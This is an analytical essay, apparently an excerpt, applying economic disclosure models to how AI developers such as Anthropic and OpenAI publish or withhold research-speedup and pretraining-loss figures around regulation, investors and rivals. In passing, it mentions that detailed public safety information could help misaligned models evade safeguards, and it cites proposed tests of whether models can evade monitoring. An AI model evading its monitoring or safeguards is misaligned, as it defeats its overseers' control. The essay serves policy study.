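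The best evidence against deliberate concealment is that Anthropic let METR publish the comparison when it could have redacted the private wording. METR had also started its wider assessment by 12 August, so a compulsory outside review would have added little to what the company was already doing. Anthropic probably believed its estimate and stated it in public with more confidence than it had. Fear of regulation may have influenced the wording, but one report is not enough to show that it did.

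By November the company was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues that it already had, given METR's finding, but that depends on the baseline. Brinsa notes that METR's baseline period may have included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained pace before AI mattered was 1.2 times METR's baseline, it would have to reach 2.4 on METR's scale to cross the threshold. But if AI was already adding much to progress during that period, the pace without AI may have been slower, and the threshold would be easier to reach.

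### Why a developer might want a high figure

Some developers may gain politically from a high figure because it strengthens the case for rules they want. OpenAI has asked for mandatory tracking of progress toward recursive self-improvement, and evidence that research is accelerating makes that request more persuasive. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code and argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations called the company "absolutely right to issue a warning" and criticized it only for understating the danger, a response that a low figure would not have earned.

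New rules can also hurt a leading developer less than its competitors. A compliance team that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but 4% at one with $500 million. A company that expects to be regulated anyway may prefer to help write the rules. Reporting a high speedup also makes a developer look advanced, which helps it win customers and staff whether or not it wants regulation.

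Anthropic could have pressed this advantage further. A company trying only to alarm or impress would have left out the caveat Anthropic attached to its eightfold code figure. Anthropic also warns investors of political backlash in its stock prospectus, so it evidently takes that risk seriously. Yet the same prospectus contains the statement about imminently meeting the threshold, which could help provoke the backlash. That statement is only weak evidence that Anthropic wants to look fast, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

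A company's public support for regulation is also weak evidence of its motives. The company gives up little by supporting legislation that looks unlikely to pass, and it can sincerely want rules for the whole industry while fearing an investigation of itself. Such a company might publish a high figure when arguing for a general law and a cautious one when reporting on its own models.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

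The most direct evidence would come from comparing private and public versions of the same estimate. A developer trying to avoid regulation would tend to publish figures below its private ones, while one seeking rules or prestige would tend to publish higher figures. Honest rounding would produce gaps in both directions. In the one such comparison in the August report, the public version was slightly lower. Evaluators with access to internal records could report the direction of each gap without revealing the private number.

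A series of figures near a cutoff could also help show whether a developer prefers to report below it. If a developer with no preference reported 20 estimates close to the cutoff, about half should fall below it, and 15 or more would do so by chance only about 2% of the time. This test assumes that the estimates are independent and that the true values are not mostly below the cutoff, so an outsider would need to see the underlying data. Switching to a new baseline just before a figure would have crossed the cutoff would be suspicious even without a long series.

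Researchers could use Jones's design to check whether published speedups fall relative to internal estimates while a legislature is considering a bill or an agency is investigating. They would need the internal estimates because a real slowdown could also lower the published figures. A developer seeking regulation would likely publish its highest figures while the bill is pending.

A developer's conduct after crossing a threshold may be the hardest evidence to fake. A company that promptly reports the crossing, accepts the outside review and meets the obligations it promised to take on is unlikely to have understated its speedup to avoid those obligations. A company that redefines the threshold instead gives readers reason to recheck its earlier figures.

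## When investors, rivals and regulators read the same figure

A developer that publishes its research speedup cannot choose who reads it. A figure that raises its share price may also lead rivals to spend more on research agents, or a regulator to impose new duties. The earlier examples mostly considered one reader at a time, or treated the harm from rivals as a drawback of publishing. But rivals and regulators also draw conclusions from silence, which changes what the developer gains by staying quiet.

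### Checkable figures with an opponent watching

Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, studied an established firm whose good news raises its share price but may attract a new competitor. Suppose investors value a developer at its speedup, which is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2. The developer can prove the figure, and it loses 0.5 in value if a rival starts a competing research programme. If the rival starts one only if it sees a high figure, investors value a silent developer at the average, 1.6. The stronger developer would get only 1.5 by publishing and the weaker one 1.2, so both can stay silent.

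If the rival instead goes ahead unless it sees a low figure, silence is worth only 1.1. The weaker developer then publishes to keep the rival out, so silence would reveal that a developer is the stronger one. An eager rival can therefore lead to more disclosure than a hesitant one.

*Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) considers a whole range of values. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates the model, in which the opponent takes a damaging action once it believes the firm's value has reached a trigger level. In one example, the developer's speedup is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and a regulator acts at 1.7 or above, causing the developer a loss of 0.5. The table shows one stable outcome.

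| Speedup | Value if it publishes | Value if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 1.4 | 1.4 | Silent |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.4 | Publishes |
| 1.7 to 1.9 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 | Silent |
| 1.9 to 3 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 | Publishes |

Silent developers have an average speedup of 1.4, so the regulator leaves them alone, although a third of them are above the trigger. The developers above the trigger can hide only because developers with smaller speedups are silent too. Full disclosure is also stable, because if readers assume that a silent developer has no speedup, even a developer just above the trigger prefers to publish and keep 1.2.

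Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing, which rules out full disclosure and means that sometimes only a middle group stays silent. If publishing costs 0.1 and the regulator's action costs 1, that group could be the developers with figures between 1.7 and 1.9. The regulator then acts against silent developers, so those with the lowest figures publish to prove that they are below the trigger.

A real developer may not know where the trigger is. *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types* (Feltham and Xie, 1992) extends Darrough and Stoughton's model to a range of possible news and an entrant that may have private information about its own costs. Firms in this model also withhold some good news and some bad news.

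Laboratory evidence suggests that disclosure depends on whether the news concerns the whole industry or one firm. In *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition*, participants playing managers tended to disclose bad news about industry-wide costs and withhold good news, and their competitors adjusted production accordingly. News about one firm's own costs had no such effect on disclosure. If this pattern carries over to AI, a developer has more reason to hide a speedup that rivals could also achieve than one that depends on its own staff or systems. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* models an intermediate case, in which a large innovation discourages a rival but disclosing it lets the rival copy part of it.

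### Why opposed readers can make talk believable

If nobody can check the figure, a second audience can make it more credible. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union. Neither the rating agency nor the union has reason to believe what the firm says in private. In public, a boast that improves the rating also raises the wage demands, so the firm may do best by telling the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

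Suppose the developer wants investors to believe a speedup 0.7 above the truth and a regulator to believe one 0.5 below it. In the earlier cheap-talk example, a bias of 0.5 or more made private talk worthless, so neither reader would learn anything from a private report. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, show that a speaker who cares equally about two audiences acts in public as if it faced one audience with the average bias. The average here is (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.1, which is small enough for the developer to say credibly whether its speedup is below 1.27, between 1.27 and 1.93, or above 1.93. If the two biases were equal and opposite, it could credibly state the exact figure in public.

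How much the developer can credibly disclose in public depends on how much each reader matters to it. If investors matter three times as much as the regulator, the average bias is (3 × 0.7 − 0.5)/4 = 0.4, and the developer can credibly say only whether its speedup is above or below 1.2. If investors matter five times as much, the bias reaches 0.5 and public statements convey no information either.

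*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) found a similar pattern for a firm that is about to sell shares and faces a competitor. The firm wants investors to think demand for its product is high and the competitor to think it is low. According to lecture slides by Raghunandan (2015), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, the firm's public statements can convey ranges but never exact figures, and they are informative only if it raises a moderate amount of money. If it raises too little, it cares mainly about misleading its competitor, and if it raises too much, it cares mainly about impressing investors.

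Newman and Sansing (1993), in *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, studied a firm whose shareholders want the truth so that they can plan their spending. The firm is then tempted to lie only because a rival might enter its market. Rahman (2012), in *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, explains that the firm can be truthful if entry is so cheap that the rival will enter anyway, or so expensive that it never will. If the cost of entry is between these extremes, a firm with much to lose discloses a range instead of an exact figure.

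Evans and Sridharan (2002), in *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms*, find that opposing pressures on a firm produce truthful disclosure when they balance, but that very strong pressure from competitors can lead the firm to understate its condition. A developer that fears its rivals or regulators much more than it needs investors could likewise understate its research speedups.

### A developer, an investor and a regulator

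A simpler example shows when a developer would speak publicly, speak privately or stay vague. Suppose its speedup is either low or high and it cannot prove which. If investors believe the speedup is high, they pay more for the developer's shares. The extra money is worth more to a developer whose speedup is high, because it can turn the money into better models sooner. If a regulator believes the speedup is high, the regulator imposes duties that cost the developer 3.

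| True speedup | Gain if investors believe "high" | Loss if the regulator believes "high" | Net gain if both believe "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| High | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Either type of developer would say "high" if only investors were listening, so investors would ignore it, and either type would say "low" to the regulator alone. When the statement is public, only the fast developer gains by saying "high", so investors and the regulator can both believe what a developer says. The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

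| Change to the example | What happens in public | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each type tells the truth | Speaks publicly |
| The duties cost only 1 | Both types say "high" | Nothing it says is believable |
| The duties cost 5 | Both types say "low" | Nothing it says is believable |
| For a fast developer, the regulator's response is worth 1; for a slow one, it costs 1 | Both types say "high" | Tells the regulator privately |
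| Without news, investors pay the high price and the regulator waits | Each type could tell the truth | Stays vague |

The private case could arise if a government helped fast developers protect their models from theft but burdened slow ones with security rules they did not need. Both types would then tell the regulator the truth in private. In public, a slow developer that said "high" would lose 1 with the regulator but gain 2 from investors, so the regulator could no longer believe the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Investors can be the private audience instead if a slow developer that misled them would lose more in later lawsuits than it gained.

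A developer gains from being vague when investors and the regulator respond differently to doubt. A slow developer gets 2 by saying nothing and 0 by telling the truth, while a fast one gets 4 instead of 1. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss who keeps two candidates for a promotion from leaving by not revealing which will get it. If the regulator imposed its duties whenever it was in doubt, and investors paid only the low price, a vague developer of either type would lose 3, so both types would prefer to speak. A regulator can therefore make developers more forthcoming by making clear that it won't treat missing information as reassurance.

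### Anthropic's essay of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share offering, without having set the price or number of shares. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which includes the company's figures on code and staff output and a warning that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

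In the essay, Anthropic also said it wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development, and expected to join a pause if other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it. It argued that stopping alone would mainly change which company was in front. This position was more conditional than the call for an industry-wide pause that Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

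Nolan reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up interest before its stock market debut. The company had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI, and the two were racing to go public. On this reading, a warning that AI may soon build itself also advertises Anthropic, whose AI is doing the building. The conditional offer to pause would carry little risk for Anthropic, since its competitors seemed unlikely to agree.

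David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already offered another explanation for the company's warnings, accusing Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic denies this. A verified pause would restrict Anthropic too, but one that preserved the current ranking would benefit a leader more than a company trying to catch up.

The essay may also have been a sincere warning, as it appeared to be. Its caveats suggest so, as does the fact that Anthropic had published research on its staff's use of AI before the filing. But Nolan notes that in February the company had dropped its pledge to train a model only if it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate.

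The date alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was courting investors. Suppose a company indifferent to investors would publish such an essay at a random time within six months, giving it about an 8% chance of publishing in the fortnight around its filing, and a company courting investors would be twice as likely to publish then. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic was courting investors should raise that to about 46%. The true ratio could easily be less than two, because a company timing its publicity for a share sale might wait until investors could read the prospectus.

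The essay's credibility depends more on whether Anthropic feared regulation than on when the essay was published. If new rules would hurt the company, a high figure that impressed investors could also alarm governments, which gave the company a reason not to exaggerate. If it expected to benefit from rules, a high figure pleased both audiences, and nothing in the two-audience models would discourage exaggeration. The critics' two suspicions are therefore more damaging together than either is alone. They damage the forecast of how soon AI might build its successors more than the figures that outsiders could check, such as the share of code written by Claude.

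### Public summaries and confidential reports

A developer can also give different readers different amounts of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends high-level public summaries and fuller private reports to regulators or trusted evaluators. The recommendations cover any model whose work shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

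| Type of information | Benefit of disclosure | Main risk | Suggested division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Shows the pace of internal progress | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Rounded or delayed figures in public; detailed compute use in private |
| Usage | Shows where an AI error could do most damage | Reveals working methods and invites scrutiny | Broad kinds of task in public; specific processes and autonomy in private |
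| Safety measures | Lets outsiders find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or misaligned models, evade the safeguards | General description in public; details of safeguards in private |
| Governance | Shows who controls the models and what uses are banned | Exposes weak procedures, which rivals may cite to excuse their own | Summary in public; access lists and audits in private |

None of the example questions that Charnock and colleagues suggest is about the research speedup. The closest ones are about the share of internal computing used to run models for such work, how long the models work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under the same division, a rounded estimate of the speedup would go in the public summary, and the method and supporting records would go in the private report.

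Reporting confidentially protects a developer from rivals better than from regulators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator could still find a company's practices inadequate after reading a private report, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check the report. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later expose it. That is too optimistic for a speedup, since a record exposes an understatement only if someone eventually learns the true figure. Giving evaluators access helps more. METR's risk report of May 2026 drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so rival developers will sometimes give the same reviewer access.

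The public part of the arrangement may also stay limited. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) studied firms threatened with disclosure rules and found that they mostly disclose just enough to prevent the rules from being imposed. They quote Harvey Pitt, a former head of the SEC, who urged hedge funds in 2007 to regulate themselves for "a few dollars more" to avoid government intervention.

Private briefings can make public statements less believable, because the developer no longer has to address both audiences with the same statement. Suppose a developer wants an evaluator to know its exact speedup but wants the public to believe a figure 0.5 below the truth. If it always briefs the evaluator fully, it has no reason to be honest in public, and the public learns nothing from its statements. Goltsman and Pavlov describe an arrangement that works better. On the scale used here, the developer says publicly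 whether its speedup is above or below about 2.46, and briefs the evaluator in detail only if it has said "above". A developer that falsely says "below" loses the chance to inform the evaluator, which is enough to keep it honest. Few regulators would accept losing the detailed briefing whenever a developer says "below", and an evaluator who can inspect the records and contradict the public summary would not need this arrangement.

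### Leaks and mismatched versions

A private report to the regulator can lose its credibility if investors might see it. Take the case in the table where a developer can credibly tell the regulator the truth in private, and suppose investors learn what it said with probability q. A slow developer that falsely reports "high" loses 1 with the regulator but gains 2q on average from investors. Once q exceeds one half, the developer gains more than it loses by lying, so the regulator can no longer trust the report. A developer might even want the report to leak, since investors may find a confidential document more convincing than a press release.

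The prospect of a leak can also prompt disclosure. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) find that some managers who expect their private information to leak disclose it first. A developer that publishes first can explain the baseline and the uncertainty before the number circulates without them.

Even without a leak, an evaluator can compare the public and private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. If readers learn that a developer's public figures usually run 0.2 below its private ones, and add 0.2 to whatever it publishes, the developer gains nothing by understating. But readers who apply the same correction to other companies will read an accurate 1.6 as 1.8, which gives honest developers a reason to understate too.

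Some mismatches are not attempts to mislead. Anthropic's August and November statements about doubling its pace differed, but both may have been accurate, since they were made three months apart. Developers could avoid much of the suspicion by giving every audience the same central estimate, with the same date and definition, and varying only the supporting detail.

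## Revealing progress during a research race

A developer that publishes its speedup during a research race gives its rivals time to copy what they learn, spend more or give up. The cost of publishing therefore depends on how they respond, whereas in Verrecchia's model it is fixed. Economists have nevertheless found several reasons for a firm to reveal its progress early.

### Showing investors what rivals will also see

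In 1983 Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modeled a firm that needs outside money to finish a project and knows more than investors about its prospects. The firm chooses how much technical knowledge to reveal. Investors then decide what to pay for its shares, while rivals use the revealed knowledge in their own research. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, describes the disclosure in their model as a credible signal to financial markets. The signal is credible because a firm that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it.

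Suppose a developer's project is worth 100 and it has to raise 20 by selling shares. If it stays silent, investors value the project at 75, so it must sell 27% of the shares (20/75) and keeps a stake worth 73.3. If it reveals its progress, rivals use the knowledge and lower the project's value by d, but investors pay the full value of what remains, 100 − d. The developer then keeps a stake worth 80 − d, so it reveals only if d is below 6.7. If it has to raise 40, it reveals as long as d is below 13.3. A developer that needs more outside money will therefore accept a larger loss from rivals' use of its knowledge to get a better price for its shares.

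Companies seem to use research to inform investors. The business school IESE summarises a study in which firms published more scientific papers when investors became less well informed about them, but did not issue significantly more earnings forecasts or file significantly more patents. The papers brought the firms more news coverage and searches for their shares.

### Making a rival give up

In Gill's own model, a leader can reveal a half-finished result to try to make a rival quit. Each firm's early research produces a result x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The leader sees its result first and decides whether to reveal it and whether to pay a cost c to continue. The rival sees any disclosure, but not whether the leader has continued, and then makes its own choice. A firm that continues ends up with a product worth (1 + x)/2 on average. If both continue, competition leaves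 each with only a fraction α of its product's value.

Disclosure has two opposite effects. It convinces the rival that the leader will continue, since a firm that was giving up would not bother to publish. It also lets a rival with a worse result close a fraction s of the gap with the leader.

With c = 0.6, α = 0.8 and s = 0.5, a rival that knows the leader is continuing breaks even when 0.8(1 + x)/2 = 0.6, so it needs a result of at least 0.5. If the leader says nothing, the rival thinks the leader may have stopped, and in the model it continues with any result above 0.33. A leader with a result of 0.6 gains by revealing it, because rivals with results between 0.33 and 0.4 would have continued, but even with the leader's help they end up below 0.5 and quit. A leader with a result of 0.9 would lose by revealing it, because the help would lift every rival with a result above 0.1 past 0.5,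 including many that would otherwise have quit.

| Share of the gap that disclosure closes | Leader gives up | Leader reveals and continues | Leader continues in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.33 | Above 0.33 | Never |
| 50% | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
| 90% | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.52 | Above 0.52 |

The leader reveals promising results but hides its best ones unless its rival can learn very little from them. It also discloses nothing if continuing is so cheap that its rival would not quit, or if competition is so strong that its rival already assumes the leader will continue. In the published version, Gill (2008) notes that a leader with low development costs can deter its rival without disclosing anything.

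Software companies have long announced products early, and competitors have accused Microsoft of announcing software it hadn't yet developed. Of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% reached the market at least six months later, according to a count Gill cites. Early announcements can also persuade customers to wait, so the delays alone don't show that the companies were trying to deter rivals.

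Evidence from medicine fits the model somewhat better. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that drug companies became 13% less likely to report clinical trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. A competitor with an approved drug is unlikely to quit, so a company has less to gain by trying to deter it. The company may also have less reason to promote a drug that is now second to market.

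### Small advances and large secrets

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a firm that has already found a cheaper way to make something. The firm chooses whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal. A competitor then decides whether to copy what was revealed, at the risk of paying damages, and the two firms compete. The innovator wants the competitor to know that the innovator's costs are low, because the competitor will then produce less. But revealing enough of the method to prove this also helps the competitor cut its own costs.

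A competitor that copies expects to pay a fraction g of its revenue in damages, so it behaves as if its cost were s/(1 − g), where s is the cost of producing with the revealed method. Suppose the old method costs 100 and g is 10%. Copying a method that costs 95 is like producing at 105.6, which is more than 100, so the innovator can patent a small improvement and reveal all of it safely. Copying a method that costs 60 is like producing at 66.7, well below 100, so a competitor would copy it and accept the damages.

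For medium-sized advances, the innovator patents the method but reveals only part of it, and the damages it expects to receive work like a licence fee. For very large advances with weak legal protection, it does not patent and relies mainly on secrecy. Copying is a real risk even with a patent. Anton and Yao cite a study of 48 innovations in which competitors had imitated 60% of the patented successes within four years.

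Legal protection for a developer's way of organising research agents is weak, because the developer would struggle to discover that a rival was using it. The model therefore predicts that developers will talk freely about modest gains from AI and keep the methods behind the largest gains secret. The prediction is less clear for a speedup figure alone, which can show that a developer is strong without showing rivals how to copy its methods.

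### Publishing to block a patent

A firm can also publish to raise the standard for winning a patent, since a patent office grants one only for a sufficient advance over what is already public. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, show that a firm may do this even when it is still trying to win the patent, because a higher standard makes the race longer. This differs from the usual explanation for defensive publishing, which is that a firm doesn't want a patent itself and only wants to stop others from getting one.

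Suppose the leader needs one more advance to qualify, the trailing firm needs three, and each firm is equally likely to make the next advance. The trailing firm wins only if it makes the next three advances, a chance of 12.5%. If it publishes a finding that raises the standard by two advances, the leader needs three and the trailing firm needs five, and the trailing firm's chance of winning rises to 23%. Publishing is worthwhile for the trailing firm if the gain of about ten percentage points is worth more than the cost of a longer race.

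Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, find that the leader may publish too, since publishing raises the standard for a patent, which lowers the other firm's expected winnings and may persuade it to quit. They also consider a private deal in which the trailing firm agrees not to publish in return for a cheap licence. Strategic publishing may be common. Gill cites an estimate that one in six of IBM's patents from 1996 to 2001 referred to the company's own earlier disclosures in its technical bulletin.

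Patent offices don't judge research speedups, so this motive seldom applies directly. But an agreed limit on AI development could have a similar effect. If every developer had to stop at the same level until it could monitor its models better, those behind would have time to catch up with the leader.

### A leader's choice in numbers

Consider a leader in a race for a prize worth 100. If both firms continue, it wins 60% of the time, so silence is worth 60. If it reveals its progress, the rival quits with probability q and the leader wins for certain. Otherwise the rival learns enough to cut the leader's chance by L percentage points. Revealing is worth

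100q + (1 − q)(60 − L),

which is more than 60 when q is above L/(40 + L).

| What the rival learns (L) | 10% chance of quitting | 25% chance of quitting | 50% chance of quitting | Chance of quitting needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 59.5 | 66.3 | 77.5 | 11% |
| 20 points | 46 | 55 | 70 | 33% |
| 40 points | 28 | 40 | 60 | 50% |

If the leader could reveal a figure without the evidence, the first row would apply, and even a modest chance of scaring off the rival is enough to justify publishing. If it had to reveal full records, the last row would apply. The chance here is the amount by which disclosure makes the rival more likely to quit, so a rival that was about to leave anyway is no reason to publish.

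A larger lead makes disclosure less attractive. A leader that already wins 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from the rival's exit. If disclosure would lower the leader's chance of winning by 20 points when the rival stays, the rival's chance of quitting has to be above 67% (20/30) for disclosure to be worthwhile, compared with 33% for the narrower lead. A rival that far behind may also be more likely to quit, but it would have to be twice as likely for disclosure to remain worthwhile.

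### Why a speedup is unlike other results

In most of these models, a firm reveals one step of its research, whereas a speedup affects every step that remains. Suppose the leader and its rival each have two years of work left at their pace without AI. The leader, with a speedup of 2, needs 12 months, and the rival, with a speedup of 1.5, needs 16. A leaked result that saves a month of unaided work brings the rival's finish forward by about three weeks. A leaked method that raises the rival's speedup to 1.75 brings it forward by 2.3 months. If four years of work remained, the result would still save about three weeks, but the method would save 4.6 months. Developers therefore have the most reason to protect their methods early in a race.

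Rivals may also respond to a high reported speedup by spending more. Jiang and Xiong (2025), in *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information*, study two firms that invest to lower their costs and choose whether to disclose those costs. When the firms compete on quantity, both disclose, invest more and earn less than if they had kept quiet. When they compete on price, disclosure leads them to invest less and earn more. AI developers that are buying as many chips as possible look more like firms competing on quantity, although they also compete on price.

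In the leader's example, publishing a bare figure was worth 66.3, more than staying silent, because there was a 25% chance that the rival would quit. If a rival that stays responds by spending more, and the leader loses another 15 points as a result, publishing is worth only 55 and the leader would do better to stay silent.

Publishing a high speedup figure can also attract staff and computing power. Researchers may want to work where their ideas get tested soonest, and a chip supplier that can't meet demand may favour the customer it expects to win. If these gains add 10 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning when the rival stays in the race, publishing is worth 62.5, slightly more than staying silent.

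### The exchange of loss curves

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published their pretraining loss, a real example of disclosure during a race. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers also express it as "perplexity". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, acknowledges that developers rarely share such data.

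OpenAI's chief scientist was the first to disclose figures on progress, on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He expected further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

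Rivals could use the curve to estimate when OpenAI will reach a given loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months. A competitor could plan its own training around that date, but it would still not know what caused the acceleration.

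Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December, "responding in kind" with a curve that began with Claude 1. 机器之心 reports that loss stood at 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025, fell to 0.250 by April 2026, and reached 0.225 in an unreleased model that November. Kaplan also published scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index: 186.3 for the November model, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

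The two curves can't show which company is ahead. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss per piece. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan also warns that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the curves' shapes are comparable.

Neither curve measures a research speedup. Loss could fall faster because of AI assistance, more computing power or a human discovery. Loss also leaves out the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. So if loss falls seven times faster, that doesn't necessarily mean research is going seven times faster.

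### Reciprocity or deterrence

Deterrence explains the exchange poorly. In Gill's model, disclosure deters a rival who doubts that the leader will continue, and nobody doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic would. A fall in one company's loss was also unlikely to make the other give up. Pachocki invited competitors to adopt the same measure, and a company trying to drive them out would have had little reason to do that. The curves might still discourage smaller developers or their investors, but there is no sign that either company intended this.

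Reciprocity better explains why a company would reveal its progress. Suppose each company gains 3 from seeing the other's curve and loses 2 by showing its own. If they choose once and separately, each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, even though each would gain 1 if both published. A company that publishes first can expect to gain only if the chance of a reply is above two-thirds. The other company has already seen that curve, so its only reason to accept the loss of 2 is to keep the exchange going. It will reply if it values the next round more than two-thirds as much as the present one.

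OpenAI had some reason to expect a reply. Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay calling for developers to slow down together, and Pachocki's post linked to it. Anthropic replied within twelve days, using the same measure. A month earlier, it had redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's equivalent loss figures. If Calvin was right, Anthropic had recently withheld information that it published after OpenAI's disclosure.

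Public pressure is a serious alternative explanation. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores or explain why they were a poor measure, and Kaplan did both four days later. Cotra had also hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Once one leading developer had published a curve, it was much easier to notice that another had not, as the theory of unravelling would predict.

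Anthropic also had a policy argument to make. Kaplan used the data to show that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and he proposed also tracking capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and AI's effect on the speed of research. The same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the threshold for California's and New York's AI laws. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic had been asking for a lower threshold since June. A company trying to influence the rules would have good reason to disclose this extra information, even though reciprocity doesn't require it.

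An earlier attempt was less successful. Anthropic urged others to match its September measurements, but OpenAI's November follow-up reported mostly different ones. Loss may have been easier to match because both companies already tracked it, while the September measurements required a new method.

Most likely, reciprocity and public pressure together determined when Anthropic published and which measure it used, while the dispute over limits determined what it added. Developers' later behaviour could help show whether reciprocity or pressure mattered more. Reciprocity is the better explanation if the companies keep updating their curves in turn while other developers publish nothing. Pressure is the better explanation if Google, which faces the same calls to publish, releases a curve without waiting for anything in return.

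### Whether a large lead would have kept them silent

The companies made the exchange when their released models had similar scores on Anthropic's index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, though the comparison favours Claude because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so three points is less than a month of progress at that pace. OpenAI's unreleased model has no published score, so it is unclear whether either company had a larger lead in private.

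If OpenAI had had a large lead, it would probably not have disclosed first. A company far ahead learns little from its rival's curve and gives away more by revealing its own. If it gains 1 from the exchange and loses 3, it should stay silent even if it is sure its rival would disclose in return. The company behind might gain 5 and lose 1, so it would propose a swap that the leader would refuse. Gill's model and the model by Anton and Yao also predict that firms hide their largest advances.

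A sincere concern for safety might not do much to change this. Pachocki's reason for publishing was to help developers agree on limits, and a developer needs such an agreement most when its rivals are close behind. A developer with a large lead can slow down alone, as Anthropic says in its policy that it would if no competitor were about to match it. Such a developer might still publish to convince a government that the danger is near, or to secure a limit that would preserve its lead.

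Anthropic's redactions in November suggest that it would not have published its loss curve first, even in a close race. It has been the first to publish other figures, including the share of research that Claude leads, but those reveal less about the quality of its training.

Agreeing on a limit could also make the curves less reliable. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Developers have little reason to do this while they are only exchanging information, but a developer near a limit based on loss would have a reason.

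An outside evaluator could make it easier for two developers to start exchanging speedup figures. If both gave it their figures and it released them together, neither would risk disclosing first and getting nothing in return. Antitrust law might restrict what they could share. A developer with a large lead could still refuse, so the best time to set this up is while the leading developers are close, before any of them knows who will pull ahead.

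## What securities law requires companies to disclose

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. It had less choice about this disclosure than about its loss curve, which it chose to publish a few weeks later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. American securities law can make a company disclose facts sooner than it otherwise might, but it lets the company decide whether to disclose most facts about research speed.

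### When a company may stay silent

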